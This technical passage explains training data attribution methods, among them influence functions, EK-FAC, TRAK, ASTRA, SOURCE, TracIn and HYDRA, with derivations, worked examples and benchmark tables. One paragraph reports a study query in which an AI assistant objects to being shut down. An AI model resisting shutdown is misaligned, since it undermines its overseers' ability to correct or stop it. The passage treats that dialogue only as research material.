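scoreⱼ = −(1/N) ∇φ(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ*).

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse Hessian, the matrix that undoes multiplication by H. The derivation assumes that the minimum moves smoothly as the weights change, which the implicit function theorem guarantees for small changes if H has an inverse. Other papers use different conventions. Koh and Liang apply the factor 1/N only when they predict a removal, and some papers take the derivative as the weight decreases, which reverses the sign.

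Multiplying an example's gradient by H⁻¹ divides it by the curvature in each direction. Where the loss curves steeply, one example can move the parameters only a little, because a larger move would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. In a flat direction, a gradient of the same size moves them much further.

For the model fitted to the points 0, 0 and 3, the optimum is the average, 1. The Hessian is 1, the gradient of the point at 3 is −2, and each point contributes a third of the loss, so the derivative of the optimum with respect to that point's weight is 2/3, or 0.667. Unrolling the three-step run gave 0.708.

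### The same formula as a limit of unrolling

Suppose that a run has come so close to a minimum that the Hessian and the gradient of example j hardly change any more. With full batches and a constant learning rate, the unrolled derivative is then approximately

d_T ≈ −(1/N) · [η Σ (I − ηH)ᵏ] · ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ*), summed over k from 0 to T − 1,

where k is the number of steps left after the example's direct effect. In a direction with curvature h, the expression in brackets is a geometric series:

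η Σ (1 − ηh)ᵏ = (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ) / h.

If ηh lies between 0 and 2, the power shrinks to zero as T grows, and the sum tends to 1/h. When this happens in every direction, the bracketed expression becomes H⁻¹, the learning rate cancels out, and the result is the influence function. Mini-batches do not change the average result, because an example's direct effect is N/B times as large but occurs in only B/N of the steps.

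In the three-point example, two errors partly cancel. Three steps cover only 87.5% of the infinite series, which on its own would lower the derivative from 0.667 to 0.583. But the point's gradients were larger early in the run than at the optimum, which adds 0.125 and brings the unrolled derivative to 0.708. After ten steps, it would be 0.669. In practice, people put the final parameters into the influence function formula because the optimum is unknown. At θ = 0.875 this also gives 0.708, but the match is a coincidence. If the run had stopped after two steps, the formula would have given 0.750 and unrolling 0.667.

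The series converges slowly in flat directions. The table compares its limit with its value after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1:

| Curvature h | Limit, 1/h | After 1,000 steps | With damping, 1/(h + 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 95 | 91 |
| 0 | infinite | 100 | 100 |
| −0.001 | −1,000 | 105 | 111 |

For a curvature of 0.001, the undamped formula overstates the effect about tenfold, and for slightly negative curvature it gets the sign wrong. The last column shows the usual remedy, damping, which adds a constant λ to every curvature, replacing H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that cutting the series off after T terms has nearly the same effect as damping with λ = 1/(ηT), which is 0.01 here. So besides making the matrix invertible, damping with a suitable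 λ roughly accounts for the limited length of the run.

### What the formula assumes and what it leaves out

The classical derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it and that the curvature there is positive in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets all three conditions. Koh and Liang trained such a model on handwritten digits, removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, and found that the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the measured ones.

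Neural networks generally meet none of these conditions. A network with more parameters than training examples can have many minima, and the one it reaches depends on where training started. Developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian H then usually has zero and negative eigenvalues, so most implementations replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix G and add a damping term λI, with λ > 0. The curvature of a network's loss comes partly from how the loss depends on the outputs and partly from how the outputs depend on the parameters. G includes only the first part, which is never negative for standard losses, so G + λI always has an inverse.

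An influence function uses only the final parameters and the training data. The order of the data, the learning-rate schedule and the stopping time affect the scores only through the final parameters and perhaps the choice of λ. Training in several stages is a particular problem. A language model pretrained on web text and then fine-tuned on conversations does not end at a minimum of the pretraining loss, so the derivation does not apply to the pretraining data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, analyzed only pretrained models and left the combination of both stages to future work.

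The advantage is that influence functions need no intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can apply them to any published model whose training data they have.

### The fragility critique

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested the formula on networks of increasing size. The first, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, was small enough to compute its inverse Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing single examples was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalizes large parameters and so adds curvature in every direction, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Because these predictions used the exact Hessian, errors in inverting it cannot explain the decline.

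On larger networks, Basu and colleagues checked the 40 training images with the highest scores for a given test image. On digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 in one with 44,000 and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. For a test image with a median loss, the correlations in the same networks were 0.82, 0.29 and 0.19. On CIFAR-10, however, one 13-layer network reached 0.63 for both test images, and 0.73 for the high-loss image when trained without weight decay.

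The worst results came from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, where the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But the measured effects were themselves unreliable. To save computation, Basu and colleagues removed an image and continued from the trained parameters for two more epochs instead of retraining from scratch. When they did the same without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68, so the measured effect of removing a photograph may have been mostly the effect of extra training.

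### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues separated five reasons why an influence function may disagree with leave-one-out retraining:

1. The warm-start gap: a network retrained from scratch may reach a different minimum from one that continues from the trained parameters. The formula describes changes near the trained parameters.
2. The proximity gap: damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
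3. The non-convergence gap: if the original run stopped early, further training changes the model even when no data is missing, as happened on ImageNet.
4. Linearization error: the formula is a first-order approximation, but removing an example is a finite change.
5. Solver error: programs only approximate the inverse Hessian.

They measured each contribution by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data. For logistic regression, all five contributions were small. For image classifiers, an autoencoder and a small language model, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were much larger than the linearization and solver errors. The non-convergence gap was the largest for the language model, which they had stopped training after ten epochs to avoid overfitting. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship between these contributions and the number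 of layers.

The three large gaps do not come from inaccurate calculation, so Bae, Ng and colleagues concluded that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. They define it by the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the trained parameters, whether or not training had converged, and f(x, θ) the network's output on an input x. The PBRF for removing example z is the θ that minimizes

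(1/N) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/N) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The Bregman divergence D measures how far an output y has moved from the original output yˢ:

D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ) · (y − yˢ).

For the squared error ½(y − t)², this works out to ½(y − yˢ)², with the network's earlier prediction yˢ replacing the true label t. The first term therefore keeps all predictions close to what they were, the second makes the network worse at example z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. θˢ exactly minimizes the objective without the second term, so training need not have converged. The damped influence function that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix is the first-order approximation to this response.

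On digits, the estimates had these rank correlations with three ways of measuring the effect of a removal on test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

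The estimates clearly match the PBRF better than either kind of retraining. But Bae, Ng and colleagues removed only 20 random examples, and with so few, two unrelated rankings often have a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction. The first column therefore does not rule out a weak relationship.

The PBRF is more like making a trained model forget an example than never having trained it on that example. That may be enough for finding mislabeled data, which Bae, Ng and colleagues give as one use, but it does not help someone who wants to know what retraining would do. Bae, Ng and colleagues therefore explain the results of Basu and colleagues without overturning them. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the reason for the fragility unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

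Later work has nevertheless adopted the PBRF. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original formula, which the survey describes as performing poorly in practice. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to justify influence scores for networks that have not converged. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests predictions for groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining. A method that does well in such a test approximates the PBRF accurately but could still predict retraining badly. Grosse and colleagues, who also validated their scores against the PBRF, acknowledge that they did not examine how well it captures what happens in training. They expect it to miss large reorganizations of a network because it considers only small changes around the trained parameters.

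### Attribution for a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the poor leave-one-out results. Because training is random, a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models, and each run draws one model from it. The paper defines the distributional influence of an example as the difference between the distributions of a model output with and without that example in the training data. This difference can be measured by the change in mean, the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

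These measures can disagree. In an artificial regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbor shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. An attribution method that estimates only average effects would underrate the neighbor.

On this view, leave-one-out tests fail mainly because they are noisy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared unrolling's predictions with the results of retraining without single examples. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero across individual models, but the two clearly agreed after averaging over seeds. This supports their explanation, but only for unrolling and on one query, and it does not show how much of the failure that Basu and colleagues saw came from noise.

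Their main theorem makes the link between unrolling and influence functions rigorous without assuming convexity or a single minimum. If SGD converges to a local minimum θ*, the unrolled derivative converges with probability 1 to

−(1/N) H⁺ ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ*) + n.

The pseudoinverse H⁺ inverts the Hessian in curved directions and is zero in perfectly flat ones. The vector n lies in the flat directions and depends on the history of the run. An influence function therefore gives the long-run effect of an example, except for the component n, at the minimum that a particular run found.

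The theorem needs several conditions, and real training meets them only in part:

- The learning rates must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate proportional to 1/t satisfies both conditions. A constant rate violates the second, and any real run, which ends after a fixed number of steps, can only approximate the limit.
- The parameters and the unrolled derivative must stay bounded. The theorem assumes this and does not prove it. In the full language-model run that Lee and colleagues differentiated, the metagradient grew until it overflowed.
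- At the minimum, an example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions. Otherwise every appearance of the example would push the parameters further along them, with nothing to pull them back.
- The nonzero curvatures must not be arbitrarily small, and training with infinitesimally small steps must approach the minima fast enough.

Even when all the conditions hold, convergence can be very slow. With a learning rate of 1/t and a curvature of 0.01, an early effect would still be about 87% of its original size after a million steps. The theorem covers only plain SGD, not Adam. If training approaches a saddle point instead of a minimum, the derivative should diverge.

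Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on a small network that predicts concrete strength. Late in training, the predictions of unrolling and influence functions had a correlation of about 0.9, and they agreed more closely at smaller learning rates. The component in the flat directions hardly affected the outputs. Fine-tuned language models can be much further from the limit. In Bergson's experiment with GPT-2, influence functions computed with EK-FAC predicted retraining much less accurately than the exact derivative did, but that gap reflects EK-FAC's own error and not only the effect of stopping early.

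Averaging over seeds also helps in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to remove 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that seemed to increase the validation loss. Test accuracy improved more, on average, when they chose the images by scores averaged over ten models than when they chose them separately for each model by its own scores. They argue that influence functions predict the distribution of outcomes across runs better than the outcome of a single run, because removing even a few examples can change the order in which training uses the rest and lead to a different minimum. MAGIC's tests avoid this by keeping the batches otherwise unchanged.

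### Solving for the inverse Hessian step by step

For each query, a program computes the vector s = H⁻¹∇φ, then takes the inner product of s with every training gradient. Computing s does not require forming the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ itself.

Koh and Liang described two ways of computing s from Hessian-vector products. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large systems of equations, finds the vector s that minimizes ½ s · Hs − s · ∇φ. Each iteration goes through the whole training set. The other method, LiSSA, samples a few training examples at each iteration to estimate H, and updates

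s ← ∇φ + (I − H)s.

LiSSA builds up the same series that connects unrolling to the inverse Hessian. In effect, it simulates many steps of training near the minimum, using the final curvature at every step. For logistic regression on digits, Koh and Liang got accurate results by averaging ten runs of 5,000 iterations each.

On neural networks, LiSSA is slow and hard to tune. It can need thousands of iterations for each query, and stopping earlier adds unintended damping. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports that in some published comparisons, influence functions computed with LiSSA did worse than inner products of the query and training gradients, which ignore curvature.

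### EK-FAC

EK-FAC replaces the iterations with direct inversion of a simplified curvature matrix. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the weights is s aᵀ, where a is the vector of inputs to the layer and s is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Each entry of the layer's curvature matrix is the average of a product of two entries of a and two entries of s. EK-FAC approximates these averages by averaging aaᵀ and ssᵀ separately, as if a and s were independent.

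For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, but the two smaller matrices have only a million each. Their eigenvectors combine into approximate eigenvectors for the whole layer. EK-FAC then remeasures the curvature along each of these eigenvectors, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence. Given the eigenvectors and eigenvalues, inverting the matrix only requires dividing by each eigenvalue plus λ. This preparation happens once per model, and every query reuses the results.

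Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application they knew of was an image model with 300 million parameters. Measured against the PBRF, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and it computed the inverse-Hessian product orders of magnitude faster. Grosse and colleagues included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptrons, one of the two main kinds of layer in these models, and searched only part of the pretraining data.

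One of Grosse and colleagues' queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 training sequences shared short phrases with the dialogue, such as "continue existing," but had little to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few words with the dialogue but had similar themes. One was a scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell almost to zero when a training sequence mentioned two key phrases in the opposite order from the query.

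Influence functions may since have reached models with 110 billion parameters, the size reported for the dattri-LLM library. Nobody can retrain models this large hundreds of times, so the evidence on how well influence scores predict the results of retraining comes from much smaller models.

### Random projection in TRAK

TRAK, Park and colleagues' method, shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which gives much shorter vectors and approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. A simplified curvature matrix built from these vectors is small enough to invert exactly. For GPT-2 small, projecting each gradient from 124 million entries to 4,096 gives a matrix with about 17 million entries. Longer vectors preserve the inner products better but take more storage and computation. TRAK also averages its results over several trained models.

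### ASTRA

EK-FAC's error is fixed, because its assumptions remain wrong no matter how much computation one adds. LiSSA can approach the exact answer, but slowly. ASTRA, the algorithm introduced in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), combines the two. It starts from EK-FAC's answer and repeats

s ← s − α (P + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI)s − ∇φ],

where P is EK-FAC's curvature matrix and α the step size. The expression in square brackets measures how far s still is from solving the equation. Multiplying it by EK-FAC's approximate inverse takes larger steps in flat directions, where LiSSA progresses most slowly. Suppose the largest curvature is 1 and one direction has a curvature of 0.001. Without P, a full step reduces the error in that direction by 0.1%. If EK-FAC estimates the curvature there as 0.002, a full step with P halves the error, although the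 estimate is off by a factor of two.

ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* tested it on tabular data, images and a fine-tuned GPT-2, and it achieved a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every case. With one model, the LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA, although the 0.6 is an average over several models. EK-FAC's low score there is probably due largely to the additional assumptions it needs for convolutional layers, the network's main building blocks.

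Influence functions have therefore performed disappointingly partly because of how programs compute them, at least when the goal is to predict the average over runs. Bae, Ng and colleagues had found solver error to be small, but only relative to the large gaps in leave-one-out tests. The ASTRA experiments removed half the data at a time and averaged the retrained models over seeds, which reduces the noise and makes solver error easier to detect. MAGIC's 0.96 came from a different kind of test, so it is not directly comparable with ASTRA's 0.6.

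When the researchers kept only the components of s in directions of high curvature, the LDS fell substantially on both image datasets they tried, which suggests that the flat directions carry much of the useful information. Strong damping, too few iterations and projections onto high-curvature directions all suppress this information. With too little damping, the estimate includes effects along flat directions that a finite run would not have had time to produce. For the main comparison between EK-FAC and ASTRA, the researchers took the damping λ from SOURCE, which averages training over a few segments and whose formulas imply a suitable value.

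## SOURCE, which averages training over a few segments

Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation) as a compromise between influence functions, which use only the end of training, and exact unrolling, which uses every step. SOURCE replaces individual training steps with averages over long stretches of the run. It therefore needs only a handful of checkpoints, but still accounts for the learning rates, the length of the run and the stage at which training used an example.

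### From single steps to segments

SOURCE starts from the unrolled derivative, which sums an example's direct effects, each multiplied by the Jacobians of all later training steps. It then simplifies this sum in four steps.

1. It takes the average over random batch orders, always starting from the same initial parameters. An example no longer belongs to particular steps. It appears in each batch B/N times on average, so its expected direct effect has the factor η/N at every step instead of η/B at a few.
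2. It cuts the run into segments and treats the Jacobians of different segments as statistically independent. The average of their product is then the product of their averages.
3. Within a segment, it assumes that the gradient and the Hessian are stationary, meaning that their averages over batch orders stay the same from step to step. One mean gradient g for each example, one mean Hessian H and one mean learning rate η then describe the whole segment. It also treats different steps as independent, although the parameters at neighboring steps are in fact closely related.
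4. It adds up the K steps of the segment. Every Jacobian is now I − ηH, so a difference that exists at the start of the segment is multiplied by (I − ηH)ᴷ, and the direct effects form a geometric series. For small steps, (I − ηH)ᴷ is close to the matrix exponential exp(−ηKH), which multiplies a vector by e^(−ηKh) in each direction with curvature h.

Two expressions now describe a segment:

S = exp(−ηKH)

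r = (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g.

The matrix S carries the effects of earlier segments through this one. The vector r collects the effects of using the example within the segment. For a run with three segments, the derivative of the final parameters is approximately

d_T ≈ −(1/N) (S₃S₂r₁ + S₃r₂ + r₃).

Its inner product with the query's gradient is the influence score. The formula depends on which segments used an example in training, but not on which steps did, so two identical examples in the same segment always get the same score.

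### Steep and flat directions

The table shows how S and r depend on curvature in a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, so that ηK = 10:

| Curvature h | Share of earlier effects that remains, e^(−ηKh) | Factor applied to the mean gradient, (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h | Damped inverse, 1/(h + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
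| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In steep directions, the effect of earlier data almost disappears, and the segment's own data has an effect of 1/h, as in an undamped influence function. In flat directions, the effect of earlier data remains, and the contributions of all 100 steps add up to ηK.

As with the truncated series behind influence functions, damping with λ = 1/(ηK) gives nearly the same result as the factor in r. The damped value is never larger, and it is at most about 23% smaller, with the largest gap where ηKh is near 1.8. If the whole run is one segment, no earlier effects remain to be carried forward, and SOURCE is almost exactly a damped influence function:

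d_T ≈ −(1/N) (H + λI)⁻¹ g, with λ = 1/(ηK).

This derivation of the influence function does not assume that training reached an optimum. The result differs from the usual formula only in that H and g are averages over the run instead of values at the end. The derivation also gives a formula for the damping term λ, which people otherwise have to tune by hand. Damping is stronger when the run is shorter or the learning rate is smaller.

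### The three-point example

For the model fitted to the points 0, 0 and 3 in three steps, one segment covers the whole run. The gradients of the point at 3 were −3, −2.5 and −2.25, with a mean of −2.583. The Hessian is 1 and ηK = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The derivative of the final θ with respect to the point's weight is then:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact unrolling | | 0.708 |
| Mean gradient, exact product of Jacobians | (2.583/3) × (1 − 0.5³) | 0.753 |
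| Mean gradient, exponential (SOURCE) | (2.583/3) × (1 − e^(−1.5)) | 0.669 |
| Mean gradient, damping of 1/1.5 | (2.583/3) × 1/(1 + 0.667) | 0.517 |

Averaging the gradient makes the result 6% too large. The point's gradient was largest at the first step, whose effect had the most time to fade, and averaging moves some of that gradient to later steps, whose effects last. The exponential then lowers the result, because e^(−1.5) is 0.223 but the true product is 0.125, and this partly cancels the averaging error. With three segments of one step each, the averaging error would vanish, but the exponential would give 0.639, which is further from the true value than the one-segment result.

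The exponential is so inaccurate here only because the steps are so large. If the run had reached ηK = 1.5 in 600 small steps, the exponential and the true product would differ by about 0.2%. Damping would still give too low a value, since ηKh = 1.5 is close to where damping and the exponential differ most.

### Training in several stages

Segments can also follow the actual stages of training. Suppose a model first trains on N₁ examples and then on a second dataset. For an example in the first dataset, the derivative is

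d_T ≈ −(1/N₁) S₂r₁.

An influence function has no counterpart to S₂. The usual workaround is to combine the two datasets and apply the formula at the final parameters, as if these were optimal for all the data, but the resulting estimate can have the wrong sign.

For example, suppose the three-step run continues for three more steps, at the same learning rate, on a new dataset of three points at 5. The parameter θ moves from 0.875 to 4.484. More weight on the point at 3 would have raised θ in the first stage, and the second stage shrinks that difference to an eighth, so the exact derivative is 0.708 × 0.125 = 0.089. An influence function on the combined six points uses the gradient at the end, where θ is above 3 instead of below it. It gives −(4.484 − 3)/6 = −0.247, which wrongly implies that the point at 3 pulled θ down. SOURCE with two segments gives 0.669 × 0.223 = 0.149, which has the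 right sign but is much too large, again because the steps are huge.

### Computation and cost

For a real network, nobody can write out H or its exponential. SOURCE uses EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are cheap to obtain. Computing S and r then only requires applying the two functions in the table to each eigenvalue. The program works as follows:

1. Save C checkpoints during training and assign them to segments.
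2. For each segment, average the EK-FAC matrices over its checkpoints, and do the same for each training example's gradients.
3. Start from the query's gradient and move backward through the segments, multiplying by S to pass from one segment to the one before.
4. In each segment, apply the factor from r and take the inner product with every example's mean gradient. Add up the results over the segments.

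This is reverse mode over a few segments instead of thousands of steps. SOURCE computes EK-FAC matrices and training gradients at every checkpoint, so its computation is about that of an influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints. Bae and colleagues usually used six checkpoints in three segments. A variant that needs less computation averages the parameters within each segment and computes the matrices and gradients once at that average, which reduces the factor from six to three.

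EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature for standard losses. SOURCE depends on this because negative curvature would make the exponential grow very large. With ηK = 1,000, for example, a curvature of −0.01 would multiply earlier effects by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Without negative curvature, the scores cannot overflow as the exact metagradient did in Lee and colleagues' full run, but the formula also misses any real growth of an example's effect during training.

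SOURCE needs adjustments for optimizers other than plain SGD. The momentum that Bae and colleagues used adds up past gradients instead of averaging them, so with β = 0.9 each gradient eventually moves the parameters ten times as far as the learning rate alone would. SOURCE accounts for this by dividing the learning rate by 1 − β. For Adam, it treats the scaling of each parameter's steps as a fixed matrix P within a segment, which ignores an example's own effect on the scaling. The damping then becomes λP⁻¹, which is weaker for parameters that take larger steps. The exponential of PH is hard to compute with EK-FAC, so for Adam the program uses a cruder, diagonal approximation of the Hessian.

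### Tests on fully trained models

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on tabular data, images and text, with networks of 560,000 to 120 million parameters. The largest was GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They trained models on random halves of the data and compared SOURCE with four other methods: EK-FAC influence functions, TRAK, TracIn (which sums inner products of gradients over checkpoints) and similarity of internal representations. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. When each method combined scores from ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

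For a network that classifies clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset, they also tested HYDRA, which unrolls training but sets the Hessian to zero, and downsampling, which compares models trained with and without each example:

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, several models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
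| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Downsampling (512 models) | – | 0.11 |

SOURCE with one model did as well as influence functions with ten. It needed no extra training runs and used as much computation as six influence functions instead of ten. The variant with averaged parameters kept three quarters of the single-model improvement over influence functions with half the computation. HYDRA's low score suggests that curvature matters a lot, since HYDRA follows every step of the run but ignores how later steps change earlier effects. Downsampling did badly, probably because training even 512 models leaves each example's estimated effect very noisy.

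The comparison probably overstates SOURCE's advantage, however. Bae and colleagues gave influence functions a damping of only 10⁻⁸, to match TRAK, which uses none. SOURCE's formula implies a damping of about 0.002 for this network's run of about 1,900 steps. With a damping of 10⁻⁸, an influence function can multiply a gradient by up to 100 million in a flat direction, whereas a run of this length could multiply it by at most about 600. Part of SOURCE's lead may therefore come from suitable damping, which an influence function could also use. Dividing the run into segments also seems to help. SOURCE with one segment, which is close to a well-damped influence function, was already effective, and three segments typically raised the LDS further.

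In the targeted removal tests, deleting SOURCE's top-ranked examples flipped more classifications than deleting the other methods' top-ranked examples. This was true even on CIFAR-10, where SOURCE did not have the best LDS with ten models. Its advantage was larger for models that were stopped early or trained in two stages.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, the conference version of the paper by Bae, Lin and colleagues, uses tasks on which a model trains in under 20 minutes, to limit the computation needed for retraining. Measuring the true effects for one task and one subset size still took up to 210 hours of computation.

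### Tests on unfinished and two-stage training

To test models far from an optimum, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and stopped training after three epochs, before the networks could memorize the errors. SOURCE, with one checkpoint per epoch, did best. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had beaten it on the fully trained models. Damping matters even more here. The three-epoch run on clothing images implies a damping of about 0.035, over three million times the value used for the influence functions.

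A simpler experiment with linear and logistic regression shows the effect of stopping early more clearly, because these models have only one optimum. After three epochs, SOURCE with a single segment had a higher LDS than influence functions at every subset size. The gap narrowed as training continued. When Bae and colleagues instead solved for the exact optimum, influence functions predicted the effect of removing data very well, even when only one example was removed.

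For two-stage training, they used two image collections:

- **Rotated digits.** A small network trained for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees.
- **Pictures in different styles.** A pretrained ResNet-50 trained for 30 epochs on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then for 10 epochs on paintings.

The queries came from the second stage, and each method had to predict the effect of removing data from the first. SOURCE used one segment per stage, while TRAK and influence functions treated the two datasets as one. In both these tests and the tests on unfinished training, SOURCE with one model typically beat the other methods with ten.

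These results support using S₂, but the change between stages was small because both taught the same task and the second was short. Bae and colleagues did not test SOURCE on the much larger change from pretraining a language model to fine-tuning it on conversations.

### Where the averages break down

SOURCE's assumption that the gradient and Hessian are constant within each segment is likely to fail before its other approximations do. The exponential approximation is accurate once a segment contains hundreds of small steps. But a network often learns an example early, and the example's gradient then becomes small. A segment that covers the periods before and after this change uses the same average gradient for both. The curvature and the learning rate can also change together, and then the product of their averages differs from the average of their product.

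Bae and colleagues expect the assumption to be a problem in the pretraining of large language models, where gradients and curvature may change drastically. Using more segments would help, but would require more checkpoints and more computation. In their experiments, they divided each single-stage run into equal parts. They suggest automatically placing the boundaries where the gradients or the Hessian change most, but they have not tried this.

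SOURCE's accuracy also depends on the quality of the curvature matrix. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* replaces r with its damped form and uses ASTRA to compute the damped form more accurately than EK-FAC can. This requires one iterative calculation per segment for each query. As with influence functions, the LDS rose in most settings, especially for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It rose even though damping can introduce an error of up to 23% in some directions, so EK-FAC's errors in r were apparently more serious.

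The researchers found no evidence that a more accurate S would help. This is probably because S is close to 0 in steep directions whatever the exact curvature, whereas r is close to 1/h there, so a factor-of-two error in the curvature produces a factor-of-two error in r. They also found no meaningful difference between averaging the parameters within a segment and using a few of its checkpoints, which makes the variant of SOURCE that needs less compute more attractive than the FashionMNIST results alone suggest.

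SOURCE is still far less accurate than exact unrolling at predicting a particular run, as Bergson's test on a fine-tuned GPT-2 showed. Better estimates of H and g could close only part of that gap, because SOURCE averages over batch orders by design.

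## Approximations that follow training step by step, and their errors

SOURCE ignores the order of examples within a segment. Other methods keep a separate term for every step that used an example, and save computation by simplifying the Hessian. Exact unrolling carries an example's direct effect to the end of the run by multiplying it by the Jacobian I − ηH of every later step, where H is the Hessian. TracIn and HYDRA omit the Hessian of the training loss. In-Run Data Shapley uses second derivatives only within a single step, and Data Value Embedding replaces the Hessian with products of gradients.

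### TracIn and HYDRA

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which divides the change in the query's loss during training among the training examples. If each step uses only one example, the change in the query's loss at that step is attributed entirely to that example. An example's score is the sum of these changes over its steps, and the scores of all examples add up exactly to the total fall in loss. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) contrasts this with methods that define influence by changing the training set, and notes that training on one example at a time would be far too slow in practice.

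With larger batches, there is no obvious way to divide a step's loss change among the examples. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use a linear approximation, which splits into one term per example:

TracIn score of example j = Σ (ηₜ/B) · ∇φ(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θₜ), summed over the steps t that used the example.

A positive value means that the example lowered the query's loss, so the sign is the opposite of an influence score's. For a small digit-recognition network, the linear approximation's estimates of the loss change at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes.

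This sum requires the parameters from every step. TracInCP approximates it by computing the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints, and assumes that training used every example once just before each checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this may make the scores less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. On the digits network, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has leveled off. Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

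*HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from the unrolled derivative instead. It follows the effect of each data weight forward through training, keeping the effects of momentum and weight decay but setting the Hessian of the training loss to zero. Without momentum and weight decay, every direct effect reaches the end of training unchanged, and HYDRA differs from step-by-step TracIn only in using the query's gradient at the end of training rather than at each step.

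In the three-step run on the points 0, 0 and 3, the direct effects of the point at 3 on θ were 0.500, 0.417 and 0.375. Without the Hessian, they simply add up to 1.292, while the exact derivative is 0.708. For the loss on a test value of 2, each method multiplies these direct effects by different numbers (with TracIn's sign reversed to match the others):

| Step | Direct effect | Exact unrolling | HYDRA | TracIn, every step |
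|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.281 | −1.125 | −2.000 |
| 2 | 0.417 | −0.563 | −1.125 | −1.500 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −1.125 | −1.125 | −1.250 |
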